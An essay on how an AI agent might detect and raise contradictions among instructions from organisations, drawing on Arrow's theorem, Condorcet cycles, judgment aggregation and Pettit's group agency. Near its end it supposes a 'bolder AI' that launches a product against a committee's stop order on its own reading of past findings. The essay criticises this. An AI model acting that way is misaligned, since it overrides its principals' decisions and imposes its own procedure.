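# When an Organisation Gives an AI Inconsistent Instructions: Whether the AI Should Correct Them and Who Decides

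## What correcting an inconsistent principal means

A company, committee or team may give an AI system instructions that contradict one another. The AI then has to follow some of them and drop others, ask someone, or propose a change. When all the instructions come from one person, there is a familiar argument for pointing out the contradiction, since people seldom want to work against themselves. It is much less clear that this argument applies to an organisation, which has many members and no single mind. Economics, decision theory and research into AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) all bear on the problem.

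### Principals, instructions and goals

Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Employers and employees are one example, and shareholders and managers are another. LaCroix (2026) applies these terms to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The AI system is the agent, and the principal may be a user, a designer or a company on whose behalf the system acts. LaCroix also allows a wider sense of "principal" that includes anyone the system affects. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about instructions, so here a principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts and whose instructions it follows.

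An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, even if it does so incompetently. An assistant that misreads the timetable and books the wrong train is still intent-aligned. It would not be if it booked the most expensive train to earn its maker a commission. To serve its principal's wishes, an intent-aligned assistant will also ask them a question when the decision matters and it is unsure of its own guess, and otherwise avoid interrupting them.

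A principal's instruction can differ from what the principal wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files. This follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. OpenAI directs its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to look for conflicts between instructions, including unstated ones. If a message contains contradictory information, which may mean that the user mistyped or misremembered something, the model should ask before it does anything consequential. The *Model Spec* also limits what the assistant may do to serve a user's goal. It can advise a user who is having trouble with a peer on how to approach them, but it may not message the peer on its own initiative.

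An AI can correct inconsistent instructions because a principal's instructions are distinct from the goals they serve. When two instructions contradict each other, the AI can ask which one serves those goals better. If the principal's wishes consisted only of instructions, the AI could do no more than report that it had failed.

### Paying to go in a circle

The standard illustration of a costly inconsistency is the money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example in which a newly appointed professor has three possible contracts. Contract X is a full professorship at $5,000, Y an associate professorship at $5,500 and Z an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because each step up in rank costs only $500 in salary. But the professor also prefers Z to X, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. Starting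 with X, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for Z, another $20 to swap Z for Y, and a third $20 to swap Y for X. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

Sensible people can have preferences like these. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in their coffee and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. They prefer one lump to two and two to three. If they have a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one lump and three, they also prefer three to one.

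A professor who looks ahead can escape the standard pump. Suppose that only the last swap carries a fee. The professor can see that accepting Y at the second offer would lead to paying for X at the third. X minus a fee is worse than Z, so the professor takes Z at the first offer and stops there. Gustafsson grants this, but describes another pump that works on people with foresight. The dean first offers to leave the professor with X and close the matter, for a small fee. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap X for Y at no charge, and if the professor refuses that, to swap X for Z, also at no charge. Reasoning backwards, the professor would take Z over X at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between Y and Z, and the professor would choose Y. The opening offer is then a choice between Y and X minus the fee, and the professor still prefers X. So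 the professor pays to keep X, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

The second pump isolates the source of the loss. Gustafsson requires the victim to know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Since ignorance can't explain the loss, the fault must lie in the pattern of the preferences. But that pattern only makes a person vulnerable to loss. Someone whose restaurant preferences are circular may lose nothing if nobody offers them a sequence of paid swaps.

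### Why an AI may speak up

Coherence-based correction means pointing out or removing an inconsistency among a principal's own goals or instructions, on the grounds that the principal would want it removed. An AI that works for the professor and notices the circle in the professor's preferences has a good case for mentioning it, since the professor is the one who loses the $60. The AI needs no opinion on whether rank matters more than pay, because its objection is based only on the professor's own preferences. Once the professor sees the three preferences side by side, the conflict is clear, and the professor can resolve it by giving one of them up.

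However, a money-pump argument concludes only that cyclic preferences are irrational, and an intent-aligned AI is meant to do what its principal wants, not to make its principal rational. The argument needs a further premise, that the principal would want the inconsistency gone. There is some evidence that individuals would. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites findings that people often violate transitivity (the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z), and even choose in cycles, while fully accepting it as a standard. The paper argues that an AI that merely imitated such choices would copy a lapse of attention when it should serve the person's actual interests.

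That is a good reason to tell people about a cycle, but a weaker reason for the kind of remedy the paper describes, which elicits preferences in a way that rules out intransitive patterns by construction. Someone who endorses transitivity in general has not yet said which of three preferences to drop. If the professor gives up the preference for Z over X, contract X comes out on top. Giving up X over Y puts Y on top, and giving up Y over Z puts Z on top. With a single person this is a small difficulty, because the AI can ask the professor which one to drop. OpenAI draws the line in about the same place. It says a model, like a conscientious employee, may politely push back against a request that runs counter to the user's interests, and should then respect the user's final decision.

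### Facts, ends and consistency

An adviser might say two other things to the professor that can look like coherence-based correction. The adviser might report that contract Z in fact pays $5,200, which corrects a factual error and relies on information from the payroll office. Or the adviser might say that academic rank is a vanity and nobody should give up salary for it, which disputes the professor's ends and relies on an outside standard of value. Coherence-based correction needs neither new information nor an outside standard, which is why it seems a modest thing for an AI to do.

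Real cases are less tidy than the professor's circle. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which treats people as holding several layers of preference at once, describes a person who pursues income to support a family, but whose growing work demands then undermine that commitment. On this account, restoring coherence may mean revising the lower goal so that it serves the higher one again. Here, unlike in the professor's circle, the layers show which goal to revise, since the person wanted the income for the family's sake. But an AI that suggests this correction has made a factual judgement that the hours are hurting the family, and a judgement about the person's ends, that family is the deeper commitment and the career only a means. The second judgement can easily be wrong, because some people work long hours for love of the work and mention the family because it sounds better. *Constructive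 Alignment* leaves room for this, since it would have systems help people deliberate and avoid making such conflicts worse.

An AI can also see an inconsistency where there is none. Someone who swaps X for Z on Monday and Z for X on Friday may have learned something in between, or may care about a difference between two outcomes that the AI has treated as the same. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a related objection, that any apparent cycle will disappear if one describes the outcomes finely enough. It answers that two outcomes count as different only where it is rational to care about the difference; otherwise no sequence of choices could ever count as irrational. This works as philosophy, but an assistant with a partial view of someone's life is poorly placed to apply it, which is a reason to ask about an apparent inconsistency rather than correct it.

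### When the principal is an organisation

Suppose the principal is a company instead of the professor. An organisational principal is a company, committee or team that acts as a principal through its members and officers, and usually several of them can speak for it. In a typical company, the board sets policy and appoints officers such as the chief executive. The officers delegate some of their authority to department heads, and committees decide matters such as budgets or hiring. An AI agent that works across the company's systems may take instructions from all of them. LaCroix treats having several principals as a source of misalignment in its own right. A system can perform almost perfectly and have workings that are open to inspection, yet still serve one group of principals at the expense of another.

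Rank settles many conflicts between instructions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chief executive who orders a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks the same AI to continue it and to post progress reports on a personal blog. The chief executive's instruction prevails because the chief executive clearly outranks the engineer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same principle generally, giving every instruction an authority level and giving priority to the higher level in a conflict.

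An AI can't use rank to choose between conflicting instructions from equals. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to run its deliveries. The head of sales tells it to get every order to the customer within two days, the head of finance caps spending on couriers, and the head of the warehouse forbids weekend work. The agent can satisfy any two of these instructions, but not all three. It can deliver within two days and under the cap by using weekend shifts, deliver within two days without weekend work by paying for express couriers, or respect both the cap and the weekend by delivering more slowly. This is one of several ways in which consistent people produce inconsistent instructions. Another is the majority cycle, in which a committee's votes form a circle like the professor's, although no member's preferences do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*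 (2025) notes that three people with different rankings are enough to produce one.

The conditions that made it easy to correct the professor no longer occur together. Each department head is consistent, so the agent cannot tell any of them that their own preferences clash. The instructions are inconsistent only when taken together, and nobody holds them all as a personal view. If orders arrive late, the loss falls on customers, on the sales staff whose bonuses depend on them, and eventually on the shareholders, none of whom gave the instructions. The person entitled to choose among the three may be a chief operating officer who has never heard of the problem. Perhaps only the AI can see the problem, because each head knows only one of the instructions. Yang and colleagues observe that an AI serving several users may see more than any one of them, and must decide what it may disclose and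 to whom. Telling the head of sales about the courier budget could itself breach confidentiality.

Rules that suit a single principal can also go wrong when there are several. Under the OpenAI rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority. This makes sense for one person, because people change their minds and the latest instruction is the best guide to what they now want. With the three department heads, the rule would let whoever wrote last decide. An AI could easily make this mistake because, according to Yang and colleagues, training data and chat formats normally put every instruction under one user role, so messages from several people reach the model as a single user's text with names attached.

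This raises two questions. The AI's licence to correct instructions rested on what the principal would want, so does it still have that licence when the principal has no single will? And if the AI may raise the inconsistency, or even remove it, who decides what replaces the clashing instructions?

One view is that an organisation that issues commitments in its own name is answerable for them as a single body, so an AI may hold it to them much as it would hold a person. A second view is that an organisation wants only what its authorised procedures have decided, and that an AI that finds a conflict should take it back to the people with authority to decide. The third view is that an organisation is nothing more than its members and their interests, and that the AI should look for the resolution that serves them best on balance. Yang and colleagues' formal model suits this third view. In it,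 the AI picks the permitted action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, where a utility is a number for how well an action serves a user. The weights, which set how much each user counts, come from outside the model.

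## How consistent members produce inconsistent instructions

People who make no mistakes can still give an AI instructions that clash. A committee can do this by voting on its options or on its reasons. Departments can do it without voting, when each looks after its own work.

### A committee that votes in a circle

Imagine a software company with a product that is nearly finished. The heads of Sales, Security and Finance form a committee to decide what to do with it. They can release the full product now ("ship"), release the full product after a security review ("delay"), or release a reduced product now ("cut"). They rank the options like this:

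| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | ship | delay | cut |
| Security | delay | cut | ship |
| Finance | cut | ship | delay |

All three are being reasonable. Sales wants the full product and would rather wait for it than sell a reduced one. Security wants the review, but without one it would prefer the reduced product, which has fewer weak points. Finance wants income this quarter at the lowest cost, so it likes the reduced product best and the delay least.

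The committee compares the options two at a time. Sales and Finance prefer ship to delay, so ship wins that vote 2–1. Sales and Security prefer delay to cut, so delay wins 2–1. Security and Finance prefer cut to ship, so cut wins 2–1. The committee as a whole therefore prefers ship to delay, delay to cut, and cut to ship. These preferences are circular, like the ones that cost the professor $60, even though no individual member's preferences are.

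The Marquis de Condorcet described the pattern in 1785, and economists still call it Condorcet's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the group loses the possibility of choosing its best option. Although each member has a best option, whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another.

Suppose the committee holds its three votes at three meetings and sends each result to an AI that plans the company's releases. Any option the AI prepares will go against one of the votes. If the AI receives only the results, and not who voted for what, it can't tell whether they came from a committee or from a single manager with inconsistent preferences.

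A real committee might well stop after two votes, in which case the order of voting decides the result. If it votes first between ship and delay, and then between the winner and cut, cut wins. If it starts with delay and cut, ship wins, and if it starts with cut and ship, delay wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome without changing anyone's vote.

Members can disagree without producing a cycle. Suppose Sales cared mostly about speed and ranked the options ship, cut, delay. Everyone's rankings would then fit a line ordered by security risk, with delay at the safe end, cut in the middle and ship at the risky end. Each member would have a favourite point on the line and like the other options less the further they lay from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked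 preferences along the same line, majority voting always gives a proper ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Here Finance would be the middle voter, and its favourite, cut, would beat each other option 2–1.

No such line exists for the committee's actual rankings, because whichever option is put in the middle, some member ranks it last. Single-peaked preferences are most likely when everyone judges the options by the same criterion, such as cost or temperature. The heads of Sales, Security and Finance are required by their jobs to use different criteria, so a committee of specialists is more prone to cycles than a group that disagrees only about how much risk to take.

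### Arrow's theorem

The company might hope to avoid cycles by counting the votes differently. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of counting avoids every difficulty. Arrow considered a group of people who each rank the same options, and asked which methods could turn their rankings into a collective one while meeting five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for every combination of rankings the members might have.
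- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every member strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no member whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of any two options depends on how the members rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

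When there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails social ordering, as the committee found. Always following the chief executive's ranking fails non-dictatorship.

The Borda count, which awards points according to each option's place in each ranking, fails independence. With two points for a first place and one for a second, ship, delay and cut each receive three points from the committee. If Sales then moves delay from second place to last, cut rises to four points and overtakes ship, which stays at three, although no member has changed their view of cut against ship. Members can also help their favourite under the Borda count by insincerely putting its rivals at the bottom.

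The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow, by requiring a group's preferences to form a ranking, had applied a standard for individual choice to groups, which have no mind that could be rational or irrational. Arrow later gave a different reason for the requirement, that a group with a proper ranking reaches the same choice whatever path it takes. An AI that serves a committee can therefore see a problem with a cycle in the committee's preferences without treating the committee as a confused person. With a cycle, the outcome depends on the agenda, and the person who wrote the agenda may have had no authority to decide it.

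One way to weaken Arrow's consistency requirement is to apply it only to strict preferences, not to ties. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the only methods this adds give a veto to each member of some inner group, whose unanimous preference always prevails. Companies that require sign-off from several departments work much like this. If all three heads had a veto, the committee would avoid a cycle but couldn't reach a decision, because the heads disagree about every pair of options.

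Arrow's theorem shows that no method meeting the other four conditions can rule out a cycle for every possible set of rankings, though a given committee may never produce one. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options or to groups whose preferences are always single-peaked. It also applies only to methods that use nothing but rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought comparing it between people made no sense. A method that uses scores, or measures of how much each member stands to gain or lose, can avoid the theorem's result.

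Some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded from Arrow's result that the "will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others reply that nobody should insist on all five of Arrow's conditions. This reply is especially strong for companies because, although voters in a democracy have good reason to refuse a dictator, shareholders may appoint a chief executive precisely to settle disagreements.

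### Majorities for the reasons and against the decision

A committee can also contradict itself on a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose a company's policy is to launch a product if and only if the product is ready and there is demand for it. All three members of a launch committee accept the policy, and they vote on each condition and on the launch.

| | Is the product ready? | Is there demand? | Launch? |
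|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every row fits the policy except the last. The committee has declared that the product is ready and that customers want it, but has voted not to launch. An AI ordered to follow both the policy and the committee's votes cannot do so. The contradiction arises because a different majority supports each condition. A and B think the product is ready, and A and C think there is demand, but only A thinks both.

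Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, but a majority of judges can accept each point while a majority rejects liability. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem affects any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and called it a discursive dilemma.

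In one of their examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Of three employees, one doubts that the danger is serious, one doubts that the guard is effective and one cannot bear the loss. Each condition passes 2–1, yet all three vote against the sacrifice. An AI that worked out the decision from the votes on the conditions would give up the pay rise against every employee's wishes.

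The committee could treat its votes on the reasons as more basic and launch, which lawyers call the premise-based approach. It could equally stand by its vote not to launch and conclude that it was wrong about readiness or demand. The logic of the policy does not determine which questions are the premises, and people disagree about which ones are.

List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. They considered procedures that turn the members' yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into a set of judgments for the group, and set three conditions on how a procedure treats members and questions:

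- *Universal domain.* The procedure accepts any combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed in the senses given below.
- *Anonymity.* The result stays the same if members exchange their judgments with one another, so nobody's view has special weight.
- *Systematicity.* The procedure treats all propositions alike. If exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither, and its verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition.

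They also required the group's judgments to have three properties:

- *Completeness.* For every proposition under consideration, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- *Consistency.* The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- *Deductive closure.* The group accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from those it has accepted.

No procedure can satisfy all of these when a group of two or more members must judge each of two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

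The launch committee shows why. Two members accept that the product is ready, two accept that there is demand, and two accept that the company should not launch. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept the launch too, because readiness and demand imply a launch, and its judgments are then inconsistent. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept the launch, but a launch implies that the product is ready, which the group has rejected. The argument extends to larger committees with an odd number of members. For an even number, List and Pettit need only split the members equally over the launch, since the group must then treat launching and not launching alike.

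This rules out any procedure that goes by the number of votes on each question, including one that requires a two-thirds majority. Groups can still make consistent decisions, and List and Pettit stress that organisations routinely do so by giving up one of the conditions. A company gives up anonymity when its directors have the authority to step in and keep its positions consistent, unless the shareholders revolt. It gives up systematicity when it votes only on the conditions for launching and derives the launch decision from those votes. It can give up completeness by acting only on judgments with very wide support. With three linked questions, a group that requires more than two-thirds of its members to agree will never contradict itself. A committee of three would need unanimity, so the launch committee would reach no decisions, because its members don't all agree on any of the questions.

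Systematicity is the hardest condition to defend, and List and Pettit call it demanding. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) divide it into neutrality, which means treating different propositions alike, and independence, which means judging each proposition without regard to the members' views on the others. A company has reason to reject both, since its own policy makes the launch depend on readiness and demand.

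The company's difficulty is choosing which exception to make. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, argues that impossibility results of this kind leave too many methods available, and that each may give a different answer. For the launch committee, deriving the decision from the conditions leads to a launch, giving Member B the final say prevents one, and requiring unanimity leaves the question undecided.

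### Three departments and 500 tickets

Members can produce inconsistent instructions without voting. Suppose the same company uses an AI to answer customer support tickets. The head of Support tells it to answer all 500 tickets that arrive each day. The head of Legal tells it to have a person approve every reply before it goes out. The head of Finance tells it to use no more than three reviewers.

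A reviewer takes six minutes to check a reply and works eight hours a day, which comes to 80 replies. Three reviewers can approve 240, so 260 tickets are left over. The AI could satisfy any two of the instructions:

| Instructions it follows | Result for the third |
|---|---|
| Answer all 500; have every reply approved | It needs 50 hours of reviewing a day, which takes seven reviewers |
| Answer all 500; use three reviewers | 260 replies go out without approval |
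| Have every reply approved; use three reviewers | 260 tickets go unanswered each day |

This is joint infeasibility, meaning the AI could carry out any smaller set of the instructions but not all of them together. The retailer's delivery instructions were also jointly infeasible.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows that the two voting paradoxes also have this form. The release committee could consistently hold any two of its three preferences, such as ship over delay and delay over cut, and the launch committee could consistently hold any two of its three verdicts. Each committee contradicts itself only when it holds all three.

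Grandi proves that majority voting by an odd number of consistent people cannot produce a contradiction if each rule linking the questions involves at most two of them. For example, if everyone on such a committee accepts that a launch requires an open support line, the committee cannot vote both to launch and to keep the line closed. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that member would have had to vote for a launch without support, contrary to a rule they accept. With three linked questions, a contradiction is possible because three majorities need not all share a member.

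Departments have less protection than this. Legal and Finance share no members, so one instruction from each is enough to create a contradiction, as when Legal wants all customer records kept for seven years and Finance wants them deleted after two.

Asking the three department heads to vote on the ticket instructions might not help. Suppose they know that the three instructions can't all be followed, and each is willing to give up one. Support would drop the limit on reviewers, Legal would drop the demand to answer every ticket, and Finance would drop the approvals. Each instruction would still get two of the three votes, so the heads would adopt all three again. Grandi gives a similar example in which three voters each choose two of three projects and every project wins a majority, although the budget covers only two.

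Unlike the conflicts in the two committees, the conflict in the ticket case depends on facts that could change. If a better screen for reviewers cut the time per reply from six minutes to under 2.9, three people could approve all 500 replies without anyone having to give anything up. On days with 240 tickets or fewer, there is no conflict. New information can also resolve the release committee's circular preferences, but only if it persuades a member to change their ranking.

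### Giving each department the final say

Letting each department decide the matters that belong to it, within clear boundaries, is an obvious remedy, but the economist Amartya Sen found a flaw in the same idea when it is applied to personal freedom. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the principle that each person should have the final say over a few private matters, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their back or belly. Sen proved that, if people may have any preferences at all, even this little freedom can conflict with the principle that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer.

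Sen's example concerned a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men whom Econlib calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd, but a similar case could arise in an office. Suppose the company is considering a public guide to its product's known faults, which Legal could write, Engineering could write, or nobody could write. Legal would prefer no guide, but would rather write it than leave it to Engineering. Engineering thinks customers need the guide and would prefer that Legal write it, but would write it itself rather than have no guide.

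Each department has the final say over its own staff's time. Legal decides between a guide by Legal and no guide, and it chooses no guide. Engineering decides between a guide by Engineering and no guide, and it chooses to write one. Both departments prefer a guide by Legal to a guide by Engineering. The company's preferences therefore form a cycle, in which it prefers no guide to Legal's guide, Legal's guide to Engineering's guide, and Engineering's guide to no guide.

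In practice Engineering would probably write the guide, since neither department can control how the other uses its staff. Both would like this less than having Legal write it. An AI that respected each department's authority would help produce this outcome. To get the outcome both prefer, the AI would have to assign the work to Legal against Legal's decision.

The political scientist Gary Miller applies this kind of reasoning to companies in *Horizontal dilemmas* (1992), a chapter of *Managerial Dilemmas*. He opens with a remark by the political scientist John Aldrich that where individuals keep any discretionary power to restrict outcomes, a group must give up either Pareto optimality or freedom from cycles. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. A company could avoid this choice by leaving no discretion to anyone below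 the top, but Miller argues that no single person knows enough to direct everyone else in a firm as though they were robots. Companies depend on specialists, whose knowledge gives them power whether or not the organisation chart does.

Sen's result depends on people having preferences about matters that are not theirs to decide. If Legal did not care what Engineering wrote, there would be no cycle. Such preferences are harder to dismiss as meddling in a company than in private life, because departments are affected by each other's work. Legal, for example, may have to defend in court what Engineering publishes.

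An organisation can delegate more completely by naming one person to decide each possible choice. *Limits on Power and Rationality* re-examines Arrow's and Sen's results using a weaker standard of rational choice than a full ranking. It finds that a delegation rule of this kind can satisfy Arrow's other demands, but that no such rule can be liberal in a sense close to Sen's. So a company can assign every decision to somebody, but it cannot expect the assignments to also guarantee each department control of its own area.

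### Telling these cases from other conflicts

An AI that receives clashing instructions may be facing one of these cases or something more ordinary. It can begin by finding out which instructions clash. Grandi notes that any inconsistent set contains a core of statements that conflict only when all of them are taken together, and that one can find this core by deleting statements one at a time. Suppose the support AI also has an instruction to reply in the customer's language. If it sets that instruction aside, the other three still conflict, so the language instruction is not part of the core. Setting aside any one of those three removes the conflict.

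Checking existing instructions for contradictions is far easier than guaranteeing that future votes won't produce any. Endriss and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a list of linked questions could ever lead consistent voters to an inconsistent result. For the classes of procedure they examined, and if some widely held assumptions are true, this problem is typically harder than NP-complete problems, which computer scientists already regard as intractable. An AI may therefore be able to explain a contradiction after the votes even if it could not have warned of it beforehand.

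Once the AI knows which instructions clash, it can check whether somebody has changed their mind. The clearest case is when the same body decides the same question twice. If the release committee prefers shipping to delaying in March but delaying to shipping in May, the May decision replaces the March one. In a majority cycle, the three votes are on different questions, so none reverses another. If the minutes record individual votes, the AI can also check whether each member's votes fit a single ranking. If they do, the cycle can be explained without anyone having changed their mind.

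Dates alone are a poor guide to which of several conflicting instructions an AI should follow. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow and its members vote against the cuts, its positions conflict, but nobody has withdrawn the January promise. An AI that let the newest decision replace the oldest would abandon the tax cuts, which most members may still support.

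Suppose two majority votes contradict each other under a rule that every member accepts, and the same odd number of people voted both times. Grandi's result also implies that consistent members with settled views cannot have produced both votes, so somebody must have changed their mind or made a mistake. The AI then has good reason to ask the committee about it. The inference fails if different members attended the two meetings, because the two majorities may have had nobody in common.

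Instructions may also seem to clash only because the AI has read one of them too strictly. "No more than three reviewers" could mean three in total or three at a time. If it means three at a time, two eight-hour shifts could approve 480 replies, still 20 too few, but three shifts could approve 720. Before reporting a conflict, the AI should look for a reasonable reading that lets it follow all the instructions. It should then confirm that reading with the head of Finance, because a reading can be convenient for the AI without being what the head of Finance meant. If the limit was meant to control the wage bill, for example, the head of Finance would not want nine reviewers.

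Finally, the organisation may already have a rule that settles the disagreement. Groups can avoid the result of List and Pettit's theorem by giving one person authority to decide, agreeing on an order of questions, or requiring a certain level of support, so these are the kinds of rule to look for. If the launch committee's rules allow it to vote only on readiness and demand, its vote against launching has no force, and the policy requires a launch. If the release committee's rules fix the order of its votes and make the last winner final, the AI has a single instruction to follow, even though a majority would prefer something else. But the rule has to cover the case at hand. A chair's casting vote would not help the release committee, because it only breaks ties and all three of the committee's votes ended 2–1.

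## The view that an organisation should be held to its own commitments

An AI may rule out the ordinary explanations and still find a real conflict among a company's instructions, even though each person who gave them was consistent. On one view, the company itself has made a mistake, because it adopted its policies and made its decisions in its own name. It can fail to live up to them much as a person can.

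### Why a group with a purpose needs to be consistent

The philosopher Philip Pettit has made an influential case for this view. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) considers groups whose members work together for a common purpose, such as companies, trade unions and political parties. Such a group has to judge what opportunities it has and how best to pursue its purpose. Its members usually need to discuss these matters, so the group builds up a record of judgments over time. Eventually that record implies an answer to a new question. A majority may favour a different answer, even if every member has been consistent. The group must then either overrule its majority or contradict its record.

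Pettit argues that a group can't make a habit of contradicting itself. Actions based on conflicting judgments cannot all advance the same purpose, and a group that takes such actions will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. A party whose promises on tax and spending conflict would become a "laughing-stock". A group therefore has to make sure its judgments are consistent as a set, and can't just rely on each member to be consistent.

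Pettit thinks nobody would take seriously a group that always restored consistency by withdrawing an old commitment, so a group must sometimes answer the present question according to its past judgments, even when most members now disagree. He allows a group to revoke a commitment occasionally, or even live with an inconsistency, as long as this does not become its general practice.

If Pettit is right, an AI has a reason to correct organisations that resembles its reason to correct individuals. An AI may point out a person's inconsistency because the person would want to remove it. A company may have no wishes apart from those of its members, but it has a purpose, and conflicting commitments make that purpose harder to achieve.

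This reason does not apply to every collection of people. An opinion poll might find majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Pettit says this would not justify criticising the public, because the public cannot check its opinions for consistency as a party can. An AI should therefore ask whether an organisation has committed itself. The AI would have something to correct if the board had adopted both more hiring and a smaller wage bill as targets, but not if a staff survey had only found majorities for each.

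A commitment need not come from a vote of all the members. Pettit notes that in most organisations the full membership votes only on general matters and leaves the rest to committees and officers. If members know they can object or leave and do neither, they endorse these arrangements. An instruction from the head of Legal can therefore commit the company, even though few people there have heard of it.

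Outsiders also have an interest in an organisation's consistency. Pettit (2001) argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that people can challenge a decision effectively only if whoever made it will answer for the reasons behind it. He imagines a person with three "selves" who is deciding whether to buy a Volvo. The economic self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. The ecological self would rather not have a car but thinks a Volvo is the best kind. The social self wants a car and thinks it should be a Volvo. If the selves voted on the purchase, the person would refuse to buy a Volvo while maintaining that they should have a car and that a Volvo is the best kind. Nobody could reason with such a person, and Pettit thinks the same is true of a group that decides this way. Outsiders could try to question the members one by one, but members come and go, and there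 may be too many of them.

### Deciding by reasons or by results

The launch committee faces the same choice as the Volvo buyer. Only Member A thinks both conditions for a launch hold, since B doubts the demand and C doubts that the product is ready.

Under a premise-based procedure, the chair takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results. Both conditions pass 2–1, so the company launches. Under a conclusion-based procedure, each member considers the conditions and then votes on the launch itself. The same members, with the same opinions, reject the launch 2–1.

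Pettit generally favours the premise-based procedure, because under the other procedure the result depends partly on something that is not a reason. Suppose that A and B had accepted both conditions and C had accepted neither. Each condition would again have passed 2–1, but the committee would have voted to launch, because the same two people supported both conditions. A supplier who was counting on the launch can dispute whether the product is ready, but cannot argue against the overlap between two majorities. The overlap still matters to the members, because it determines whether one or two of them want the launch.

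A requirement to be consistent does not by itself favour a launch, because the committee could meet it by withdrawing one of its findings instead. Pettit also claims that a group must often let its earlier judgments stand. This gives the launch some support, but the claim describes only a general tendency.

### Trial votes

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) describes a procedure in which members take a trial vote on a question without fixing the premises in advance. Someone then checks the result against the group's other judgments. If they find an inconsistency, they tell the members before the result becomes final, and the members discuss which judgment to revise.

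Suppose the launch committee's trial votes come out as before, and the chair announces that they conflict with the policy. B then persuades A that there is too little demand by explaining that the sales forecast covers only existing customers. The committee finds that the product is ready but lacks demand, and decides not to launch. If A had persuaded B instead, the committee would have found that both conditions held and launched. B might also still doubt the demand but agree that the committee should stand by its finding and launch.

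Trial votes leave the members to decide what to revise, but they help only if the members can agree. An AI would be well suited to the checking, which is tedious for people when the record is long. It could do this without having an opinion on whether to launch the product.

### What the AI would do

Suppose the company adopted its launch policy in January. The committee found in March that the product was ready and in April that there was demand for it. In June the committee votes against launching and tells the company's AI to stop the preparations. This kind of conflict can build up even if the members of each majority voted for different reasons because, as Pettit points out, the group's past decisions can still imply an answer to the next question.

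On this view, the AI would first collect the company's commitments from its charter, policies and committee minutes. It would include promises to customers or regulators, but leave out drafts and any remarks that members made only on their own behalf. For each commitment, it would note who made it, when, and whether it is still in force.

The AI would then look for the smallest set of commitments that conflict. Here, that set is the January policy, the March finding, the April finding, and the June vote.

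Next, the AI would write to the committee, quoting the four commitments with their dates. It would explain that the committee could launch after all, withdraw either of its findings, or have the policy changed. It should not describe the June vote as the mistake, since the record doesn't show which of the four is wrong.

Finally, the AI would ask the committee to revise one of the conflicting instructions. While it waits, it should obey the instruction to stop, because restarting preparations is easier than recalling a product.

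A bolder AI might treat the policy and the two findings as settled and go ahead with the launch. Pettit describes a human chair doing something similar at the worker-owned company that was considering a guard against electrocution. Once each condition has passed, the chair can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise, although no employee yet intends it. But the chair has this authority because the group has adopted the premise-based procedure. If the launch committee has not adopted it, an AI that launched on the basis of the minutes would be imposing its own procedure.

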